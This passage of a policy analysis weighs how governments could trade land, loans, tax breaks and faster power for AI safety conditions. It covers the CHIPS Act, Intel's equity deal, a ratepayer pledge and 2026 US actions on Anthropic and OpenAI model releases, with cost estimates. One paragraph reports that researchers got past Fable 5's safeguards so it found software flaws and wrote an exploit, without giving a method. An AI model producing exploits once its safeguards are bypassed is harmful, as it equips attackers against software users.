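Commerce added its own terms. A company that received more than $150 million had to plan for its workers' child care and share some of its profits with the government if they greatly exceeded the company's own forecasts. TSMC also agreed not to buy back shares for five years, with some exceptions. That promise changed little for TSMC, because it returns money to shareholders almost entirely through dividends.

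The limits on China were more of a sacrifice, especially for Samsung and the memory chip company SK Hynix, which both have large factories there. But it is hard to tell how much the grants changed what the companies did, because export controls introduced in October 2022 already restricted the equipment they could bring into China. A company that couldn't get the machines for an expansion gave up less by promising not to expand.

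The CHIPS Act shows that companies will accept rules on their conduct abroad when support is large and the government can recover it. It is weaker evidence that they would accept a very expensive rule, since the law paid for an unusually large share of each project and other laws already imposed some of the cost.

### How Intel's grant became a government stake

By the summer of 2025, Intel had received $2.2 billion of its grant. In August, the Trump administration agreed to provide the remaining $5.7 billion, plus $3.2 billion from a program for making military chips, in exchange for Intel shares. The government got 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, or just under 10% of the company.

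Intel had already won the $8.9 billion, although it still had to earn it by building. It gave up shares that were worth more than that. Four days before the deal, the Japanese investor SoftBank had agreed to buy Intel shares at $23. At that price, the government's shares were worth:

433.3 million × $23 = about $10.0 billion

Even if Intel had expected to lose all the unpaid money by refusing, the exchange alone would have left its shareholders about $1.1 billion worse off, so Intel must have valued something else in the deal. The administration dropped the construction milestones for the original grant and gave up its rights to share Intel's profits and to reclaim the $2.2 billion. Intel also needed the president's goodwill, because two weeks earlier he had called for its chief executive to resign.

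A government can bargain a second time over money it has promised but not yet paid. The administration used this chance to get shares in Intel, but gave up much of its control over what the company did. It took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. A few of the original restrictions remained, including those on expanding in certain countries.

Reopening a deal this way could also reduce the government's leverage in the next one. A developer that expects the government to change the terms will value a promised loan or grant less and accept fewer conditions to get it. A safety condition is more likely to last if both sides know from the start when the government can revise it.

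### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

On March 4, 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed a White House pledge to keep data centers from raising other people's electricity bills. Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades* describes the ceremony's main promises. The full text, the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), contains five:

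1. to build, bring or buy new power supply for their data centers and pay its full cost
2. to pay for the power lines and grid upgrades that the data centers need
3. to pay for this power and infrastructure whether or not they use it
4. to hire and train local workers
5. to help prevent blackouts, by sharing backup power where possible

In July, the White House announced that more than 200 companies and officials had signed the pledge, including utilities, data center developers and 23 Republican governors. Engadget's *More than 200 companies sign Trump's 'pledge' to protect consumers* reports that the pledge is not binding and seems to carry no penalty. The pledge names no one to check whether a company has paid its share. The governors promised to carry out its principles only "to the greatest extent possible in our respective positions".

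The companies gave up little by signing the pledge, because many states were already introducing large-load tariffs, which are separate electricity prices and contract terms for very large customers. A company facing such a tariff has to pay for grid upgrades whether or not it signs a pledge.

State regulators can make these promises enforceable by writing them into a utility's prices and contracts. When Duke Energy joined the pledge in July, North Carolina's governor and attorney general asked it for enforceable protections for the state's customers (McLaughlin, 2026, *NC leaders push Duke Energy*).

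The House also moved to turn part of the pledge into law, voting 417–3 in September for a bill that would make data centers using at least 100 megawatts pay for the grid upgrades they require (Center for Data Innovation, *Ratepayer Protection Act Should Apply to All Large Electricity Users*, 2026). The research firm ClearView Energy Partners thought the bill would "largely reinforce" a change already under way in the states and was unlikely to pass the Senate before the midterm elections (Howland, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*, 2026).

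A utility commission can make a data center pay for a substation by adding the cost to the center's electricity bill. A voluntary promise about model testing would be harder to enforce, because no state regulator has a similar way to hold OpenAI to commitments about its models. A law or contract would have to create one.

### Proposals to attach more conditions

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favors faster construction, has proposed "special compute zones" where the government would speed up permits and power for very large AI data centers, and developers would strengthen their protection against theft in return. The AI Now Institute would use federal support to pursue a much longer list of aims, including higher wages and renewable energy.

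These aims compete with one another. If a company has to meet several conditions to receive its support, it adds up their costs:

*K*₁ + *K*₂ + … + *K*ₙ ≤ *V* − *A*

Suppose a company will accept conditions costing up to $320 million in return for a $320 million exemption from a state. If a clean power requirement costs the company $200 million and higher wages cost $80 million, the state can add a safety condition costing at most $40 million. If it added a $50 million safety test, the company would turn down the whole package, and the state would lose the clean power and higher wages too.

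The journalist Ezra Klein made a related criticism of the CHIPS Act in 2023, arguing that Democrats kept adding worthy goals to projects until the projects became slow and expensive. His criticism is a good reason to keep a safety condition short and leave out unrelated demands. It is a weaker argument against model testing, which need not delay construction.

Conditions on support can also give officials power that they later misuse. The James Madison Institute makes this argument about government review of models before release. It argues that an administration that can block a developer's revenue can demand concessions, and that demands about safety could turn into control over what models say. A developer can turn down a tax break more easily than it can give up releasing a model, but one that desperately needs a loan guarantee may feel unable to refuse the conditions.

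The U.S. Constitution limits the conditions the government can attach to its support. In 2013, the Supreme Court struck down a rule that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS must adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court held that the government could decide what its own money paid for, but could not use the money to control the groups' speech outside the program. A court might apply the same reasoning to a condition on what a developer's models say about politics. Requiring tests of whether a model helps people build weapons would probably be safer legally, although a developer could object if the requirement also covered models that never used the data center the government supported.

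### How the government restricted models without offering support

In June 2026, the federal government influenced two developers' releases without offering either developer land, loans or tax relief.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2 | President Trump signed an order on access to frontier models before release |
| June 9 | Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
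| June 12 | The Commerce Department imposed export controls, and Anthropic withdrew both models |
| June 26 | OpenAI gave about 20 companies access to GPT-5.6 |
| June 30 | The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Anthropic |
| July 8 | The administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch |

The June 2 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies to design a voluntary framework for testing models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, using classified tests. Developers can let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using its section on the framework to create a licensing requirement. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the administration could not have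 created one anyway without a law authorizing it.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and finds software flaws better than almost any human expert. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that day. Anthropic complied with the order, though its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called it a misunderstanding.

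Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and write code to exploit one of them. Officials first spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, according to *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026). A senior official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to officials' concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

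Anthropic disputed how dangerous the finding was. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit. The company still trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, though it also refuses harmless requests from programmers more often.

Anthropic also promised the government:

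- earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards
- quick warnings about serious ways around those safeguards
- staff and a significant amount of computing power for joint research
- help in developing a common testing standard for the industry

The Commerce Department lifted the export controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. In under three weeks, the government obtained much of what it would have sought through a lease under Executive Order 14141, and some things the order did not require, such as computing power for government tests.

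Anthropic had already worked with the government on testing for nearly two years, and its list includes some of that earlier work. The safety benefit may also have been small. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy in Focus, argues that the controls were hard to sustain while similar abilities remained available elsewhere. But the promise of earlier access could matter more than the filter, because it also covers future models.

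### OpenAI's limited release

The White House cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 before its wide release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees the government was approving access "customer by customer".

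OpenAI presented its cooperation as voluntary. It wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, but that a limited release was the best way to reach a wider release within weeks.

OpenAI had good reason to agree even if it doubted that the government could legally stop it. Let *L* be what a developer would lose if the government used its legal powers, and *q* the chance that it would do so successfully. The developer should comply with a request if:

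*K* ≤ *qL*

The government cleared GPT-5.6 for broad release 12 days after the limited launch, while Anthropic's public model was offline for about 19 days. Counting only lost days, and assuming an order against OpenAI would also have lasted 19 days, OpenAI should have accepted the 12-day delay if it thought the chance of an order for refusing was above roughly 12/19, or 63%. The real threshold was probably lower, because suspending a released model disrupts customers who have started to rely on it, whereas OpenAI could keep serving about 20 companies during its preview.

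The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration has built a licensing system in all but name. It treats the controls on Anthropic as a threat to every developer that releases a frontier model afterward. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from the political right. OpenAI had planned an open launch but changed that plan two weeks after Anthropic had to shut off its models for customers. No one outside the two companies and the government can be sure how much the threat influenced OpenAI, and OpenAI had its own reasons to stay on good terms with its regulators.

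### Whether legal power works better than support

A developer that refuses a condition on a tax exemption loses the exemption, while one that defies an export control order risks penalties and the revenue from its most advanced model. The value of a subsidy therefore does not limit what the government can demand through a legal order. Export controls also applied to Anthropic directly, so officials could reach it without going through a landlord or a cloud company.

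Speed is another advantage. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and Anthropic withdrew the models that day, whereas a county could need months to withdraw a tax break.

However, the legal basis for the order is uncertain. The Commerce Department can notify a single company that it needs a license for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export. The user never receives the model itself, and the department has historically treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, but it restricted foreigners from every country.

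The department could reply that users can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on many of its answers. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this unpersuasive, because export rules already exclude finished software that a skilled engineer could take apart to learn how it works. A company sued over the order on June 23, but Anthropic had complied 11 days earlier and was already negotiating. The government can win concessions even when its legal position is weak if a developer can't wait for a court to rule. If courts rejected the department's interpretation, *q* would fall and developers would have less reason to comply with later requests.

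Secrecy makes the arrangement harder to rely on, because a developer can't plan for a test if it doesn't know when it will need one. The administration finalized its voluntary framework in August but did not publish it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. It later refused to give a nonprofit important documents about the framework, despite an agreement reached in September after a lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions*, an October Lawfare article, that the public doesn't know which models the framework covers or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

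Politics could also affect the tests. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the Commerce Department's testing center, apparently CAISI under a new name, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's. Officials could also favor certain companies when granting loans and land, but a lease at least puts the company's obligations in writing, which gives the company a document it can rely on in court.

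The main advantage of support is that governments can attach conditions by contract. A developer that has signed a contract can't easily argue that the government lacked the authority to ask for tests, and the contract can require tests for years. Anthropic's June promises depend on its continued cooperation unless a binding agreement backs them. The government could have made such promises more durable by writing them into a power contract or loan guarantee that the developer needed.

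The CHIPS Act, the strongest precedent for changing a company's conduct through support, relied on both money and law. Congress wrote the limits on China into the statute, Commerce put them in contracts, and export controls made the companies' alternatives worse. In the AI cases, the government has used these tools separately. Executive Order 14141 offered land in exchange for tests but never led to a contract, while the June 2026 controls produced promises without a clear law behind them.

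A law requiring tests before release would cover developers whether or not they took public support. Anthropic itself argues that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by statute. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure and court review. With such a law, the government would no longer need to use its leverage from public support to secure basic testing, and could use it to ask for things the law did not require, such as the staff and computing power that Anthropic offered for joint research.

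## What support is worth compared with what safety conditions cost

No company has yet had to decide whether a tax break or a faster grid connection is worth accepting a costly rule about its AI models, but both sides of *K* ≤ *V* − *A* can still be estimated for one large campus. The amounts below are present values at a discount rate of 8%. Most are before federal income tax, which reduces the value of support and the cost of conditions by similar proportions.

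### What a gigawatt costs to build

A one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion, according to *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026). Scaling up the paper's 200-megawatt example gives $28 billion for computing equipment, $11 billion for buildings and $2 billion for power infrastructure.

Other estimates differ widely. In June 2026, the research firm Bernstein put the cost of a gigawatt with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips at $47.3 billion, according to 卜's *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*. By October, its estimate for the same chips was $39.5 billion, according to 东方财富网's *海外研选* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, puts the cost of a gigawatt at $60 billion to $80 billion in The Daily Star's *AI dreams crash into stark $7tn reality*.

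### What four kinds of support are worth

**Sales tax exemption.** At a 6% tax rate, an exemption on $28 billion of equipment saves $1.7 billion. A company that refused the state's condition could pay that tax or build in another state with an exemption. Suppose the best site in another state would open a month later. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models a 100-megawatt American data center and finds that a three-month delay would cost it $178 million. At that rate, a one-month delay would cost a campus ten times as large about $0.6 billion. Moving would be cheaper than paying the tax, so the state's leverage is about $0.6 billion.

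**Cheaper loan.** Bank of America recently helped raise $14 billion of debt for a gigawatt-scale campus for Oracle in Michigan (Gombar, *Bank of America's Robust AI Data Center Deal Pipeline*). If a neocloud could borrow that much privately at 7.25%, a ten-year federal loan at 5% would save it $315 million a year, or $2.1 billion in all. A landlord building for a frontier lab might save a similar amount. A hyperscaler already borrows at low rates, so a federal loan half a point below its own rate would save it about $0.5 billion in all.

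Getting power six months sooner is worth about $3.5 billion per gigawatt to a developer, based on the Carnegie model, in which a six-month delay costs $353 million per 100 megawatts. The earlier estimate, based on Anthropic's revenue, implies $6.5 billion per gigawatt, but it assumes that the developer never recovers the delayed profit. If a private site would open only two months after the government's, the leverage is about $1.2 billion per gigawatt, using the Carnegie figure.

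**Guarantee in a credit squeeze.** Suppose lenders stop financing new campuses for a year. A lab that rents its computing would have to wait, at a cost of about $5.4 billion per gigawatt in the Carnegie model. A neocloud would normally find the campus worth building even with the 7.25% loan, so a guarantee that lets it borrow at 5% is worth at least the $2.1 billion of interest it saves. A hyperscaler could pay for the campus from its operating cash flow, so the guarantee would be worth little more to it than the cheaper loan.

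### What four conditions would cost

The estimates below are for a developer with Anthropic's revenue and a condition that lasts five years. Google and Meta do not report comparable revenue for their models.

Publishing a safety framework would cost a large developer almost nothing extra. California already requires developers to review their frameworks every year and publish a transparency report before releasing a frontier model, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* explains. Khan considers publication the easiest part of OpenAI's proposal to start because templates exist, but warns that developers could redact almost anything. A condition on public support would add more if it required developers to file an unredacted copy with the government.

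The closest official cost estimate is for a reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden. *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?* calculates that, by the department's estimate, the rule would take each of 15 companies 333 hours a year. At $101 an hour, the rate for lawyers in a California study, that is about $34,000 a year for each company. Business groups called the estimate much too low, and the head of a crypto payments company suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year. She doesn't run an AI lab, but even $10 million a year would cost a developer only $40 million over five years.

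**Outside testing.** Testing would cost $100 million a year, or about $400 million over five years, assuming 20 full-time staff at $500,000 each, a $5 million audit and 10 megawatts of computing. The computing accounts for $85 million of the yearly cost, based on Epoch AI's estimate that a hyperscaler's data center costs $8.5 million per megawatt a year. The total is probably too high, since 10 megawatts is a lot of computing for tests.

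A developer that must wait 30 days before each major release can still sell its older models, so it loses only the extra revenue from the new one. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was equivalent to $46 billion a year. By October 31, its annualized revenue was about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That is an increase of around $6 billion a month. The third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion reported in Dina's *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (2026) fits the same trend.

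Let *G* be the monthly growth in the run rate, *L* the number of months by which the condition delays new models, and *a* the share of growth that depends on those models:

revenue lost per year = *a* × *G* × *L*

If every model comes out a month late and half of Anthropic's growth depends on new models, the company loses 0.5 × $6 billion × 1, or $3 billion a year. The number of releases doesn't change this loss, because the company is always one month behind.

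The share *a* is a guess. Anthropic doesn't have enough computing power to meet demand, so some of its growth comes from new data centers. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) reports that the company disclosed a delay of more than a month in training a new model. Its revenue kept growing quickly, which suggests a low *a*, but the delay may not have affected revenue yet.

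**A limit on how fast capabilities may grow** creates a delay that gets longer every year. If the limit slowed progress by a quarter, the developer would be three months behind after one year and 15 months behind after five. With the same *a* and *G*, the annual loss would rise from $4.5 billion in the first year to about $40 billion in the fifth.

| Condition, over five years | Low | Middle | High |
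|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | About zero | $3 million | $40 million |
| Outside testing | $40 million, if it needs only staff | $400 million | $3.2 billion, if it also delays each release by a week |
| 30-day wait | $2.4 billion, if *a* is 10% | $12 billion, if *a* is 50% | $24 billion, if *a* is 100% |
| Limit on growth | $34 billion, if it slows progress by a tenth | $84 billion, if by a quarter | $169 billion, if by half |

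Most of the cost comes from delay. A week's delay costs the developer seven times as much as the testing itself, so the condition is much easier to accept if testers can work while the developer runs its own checks.

### Which support could pay for which condition

Each cell shows the leverage from one campus and the most demanding condition that leverage could pay for. A neocloud's customer would have to meet the condition, and the neocloud would compensate the customer with a lower price. Neoclouds and labs would also share the benefit of a tax exemption or faster power with their customers or suppliers.

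| Support | Hyperscaler | Neocloud | Lab that rents computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales tax exemption | $0.6 billion: testing | $0.6 billion: testing | $0.6 billion: testing |
| Cheaper loan | $0.5 billion: testing, but only just | $2.1 billion: testing | $2.1 billion: testing |
| Power six months sooner | $1.2 billion: testing | $1.2 billion: testing | $1.2 billion: testing |
| Guarantee in a credit squeeze | $0.5 billion: testing, but only just | At least $2.1 billion: testing, perhaps a wait at the low estimate | $5.4 billion: testing, or a wait at the low estimate |

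Any of these kinds of support could cover the cost of a safety framework and outside testing. A 30-day wait costs more than the support is worth in nearly every case, and a limit on growth costs at least six times what the most valuable support in the table is worth.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend that governments offer faster reviews instead of spending public money on a lucrative industry. They suggest reserving these reviews for projects that meet criteria such as using clean energy or investing in the grid. A testing agreement could be another criterion and would cost the government very little to offer.

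### How the answer changes with the assumptions

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Another site is just as good and offers the same support | Leverage falls to zero |
| No other state offers a tax exemption | Leverage from the exemption rises from $0.6 billion to $1.7 billion |
| No other state offers one, and a gigawatt costs $80 billion | It rises to $3.3 billion |
| No other site can open within six months of the government's | Leverage from faster power rises from $1.2 billion to $3.5 billion |
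| The same, and the developer loses delayed profit for good | It rises to $6.5 billion |
| Anthropic's growth falls by half | The wait costs $6 billion instead of $12 billion |
| The developer would have spent 20 of the 30 days on its own tests anyway | The wait costs $4 billion |

The construction cost matters only when the company has no good alternative. In the main example, a more expensive campus would get a larger tax exemption, but the company could get an equally large one in another state.

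The exemption may also be worth more than $1.7 billion. The Carnegie model estimates that losing state tax incentives would cost $338 million per 100 megawatts, or $3.4 billion per gigawatt, which is almost as much as a six-month delay would cost. That estimate covers 12 years, so it presumably includes savings on replacement servers.

Government support could cover the cost of a 30-day wait if several assumptions change together. A government that controlled the only site with early power could offer support worth $6.5 billion, while a wait that mostly overlapped with existing tests would cost $4 billion. Slower growth would also lower the cost, and Ehsan (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* that Anthropic warns in its own filing that growth may slow sharply. But even if growth fell by half, a limit that slowed progress by a tenth would still cost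 $17 billion.

### If rivals have to wait too

A developer that waits alone loses customers to competitors. If every developer waits, each loses only the sales that customers put off until its new model arrives. Suppose $8 billion of the $12 billion cost comes from customers who switch to a rival. A rule that made every developer wait would then cost each one $4 billion.

This is a strong argument for a law, but a weaker one for an offer that developers can refuse. Even if the government offers all of them the same deal, any developer can turn it down and release its models a month before the rivals that accept. Accepting therefore still costs a developer $12 billion compared with refusing, made up of $4 billion in postponed sales and $8 billion in business it could have won.

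The government could solve this by starting the wait only once every major developer has signed. If one refused, nobody would wait, so refusing would no longer win customers, and accepting would cost $4 billion. In a credit squeeze, a guarantee worth $5.4 billion could persuade a lab like OpenAI to sign. But Google and Meta would have to sign too, and in the main example no support for a single campus is worth more than $1.2 billion to them. The companies that need public support least could therefore block the agreement.

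### Political goodwill

A company may also accept a condition because it wants to stay on good terms with officials. If that goodwill is worth *W*, it accepts when:

*K* ≤ *V* − *A* + *W*

Anthropic has reason to value government goodwill. In its prospectus, it warns investors that government actions could cost it revenue, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). After the Commerce Department lifted its June 2026 export controls on two Anthropic models, FutureSearch updated its 90-day forecast of the company's value. The pessimistic case recovered from about $627 billion toward $720 billion, while the median stayed near $1.1 trillion.

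If another order cost Anthropic half its revenue for a month, the company would lose about $3.4 billion. If accepting a condition made such an order ten percentage points less likely, the goodwill would be worth about $340 million. That would nearly pay for five years of outside testing but cover only a small part of the cost of a 30-day wait.

Goodwill can also disappear when officials change, and a company can earn it in other ways, such as by signing a pledge. If a government relied on goodwill, developers might stop cooperating after an election.

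### Training somewhere else

A condition that applies only to models trained at one campus costs the developer no more than moving the training elsewhere, so the 30-day wait in the table applies to the whole company. But the government is offering support for only one campus, and support for many would change the comparison. Anthropic expects $451.6 billion of its purchase and lease commitments to fall due by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes. At Epoch AI's cost per megawatt, that would pay for about 13 gigawatts running throughout the period, or perhaps 10 after allowing for its suppliers' profit.

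If one government could bring power to ten one-gigawatt campuses two months sooner than anyone else, its leverage would be about $12 billion, equal to the middle estimate for the cost of a 30-day wait. In practice, these campuses will be spread across different states and utilities, and many already have signed contracts.

### Clawbacks and payment in stages

A company might accept support and then break the condition. A clawback is a contract term that makes it repay the support if it does. The company will comply only if the expected repayment is at least as large as what it gains by breaking the condition:

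chance of having to repay × amount repaid ≥ gain from breaking the condition

Suppose a developer releases six models a year, and waiting 30 days before each release costs it $3 billion a year in total. Releasing one model early would then gain it $0.5 billion. If it did so, the state could reclaim a $1.7 billion tax exemption. If the developer thinks there is a 50% chance of having to repay it, the expected penalty is $0.85 billion, and the developer is better off financially if it waits. If it thinks the chance is 25%, the expected penalty falls to about $0.43 billion, which is less than the gain from releasing early.

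By comparison, the maximum fine under New York's frontier AI law is $3 million, for a repeat violation, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

A government can also provide support in stages, so that it always has something left to withhold. It could exempt each new generation of servers separately, or release a loan in installments after each year's tests. At every stage, the support still to come has to be worth more than the remaining cost of meeting the condition. For example, a loan that saves a developer $315 million a year could keep it running tests that cost $100 million a year. If the developer received all the savings in the first two years, it would have little reason to continue testing in the third.

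A government can't take back the benefit of getting power sooner, but it could connect a large campus in stages and require compliance before each stage. It could also ask the developer for a deposit at the start, which the developer would lose if it broke the condition.

### The lender's problem

A lender can usually demand immediate repayment if the borrower breaks the contract. With a data center loan, doing so may be too risky for the government. Suppose it lends a landlord $14 billion and the tenant, a frontier developer, refuses a safety test. If the government demands repayment, the landlord can't pay, and the buildings sell for 70% of the debt, the government loses $4.2 billion. The landlord may go bankrupt even though it did nothing wrong, and the developer could rent elsewhere.

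The loss could easily be larger. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that these loans depend on a few tenants and on buildings and equipment whose future value is uncertain. A campus designed for one developer is worth least just after that developer leaves. The landlord and tenant know this, so they may doubt that the government would call in the loan.

A higher interest rate is a more believable penalty. The contract could raise the rate from 5% to the private rate of 7.25% until the developer complied. The borrower would keep the loan but lose the $315 million a year it had been saving, and the lease would have to pass that cost on to the developer. Even the higher rate could be dangerous for a heavily indebted neocloud, so the government might do better to withhold the next installment of the loan.

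If the government could cancel a loan guarantee whenever a developer missed a safety test, lenders would charge a higher rate from the start to cover the risk of losing their protection. The government therefore has to keep its promise to the lenders and penalize the developer instead, for example by raising the annual fee for the guarantee. On a $14 billion loan, each percentage point added to the fee would cost the developer $140 million a year, which is more than the estimated annual cost of outside testing.
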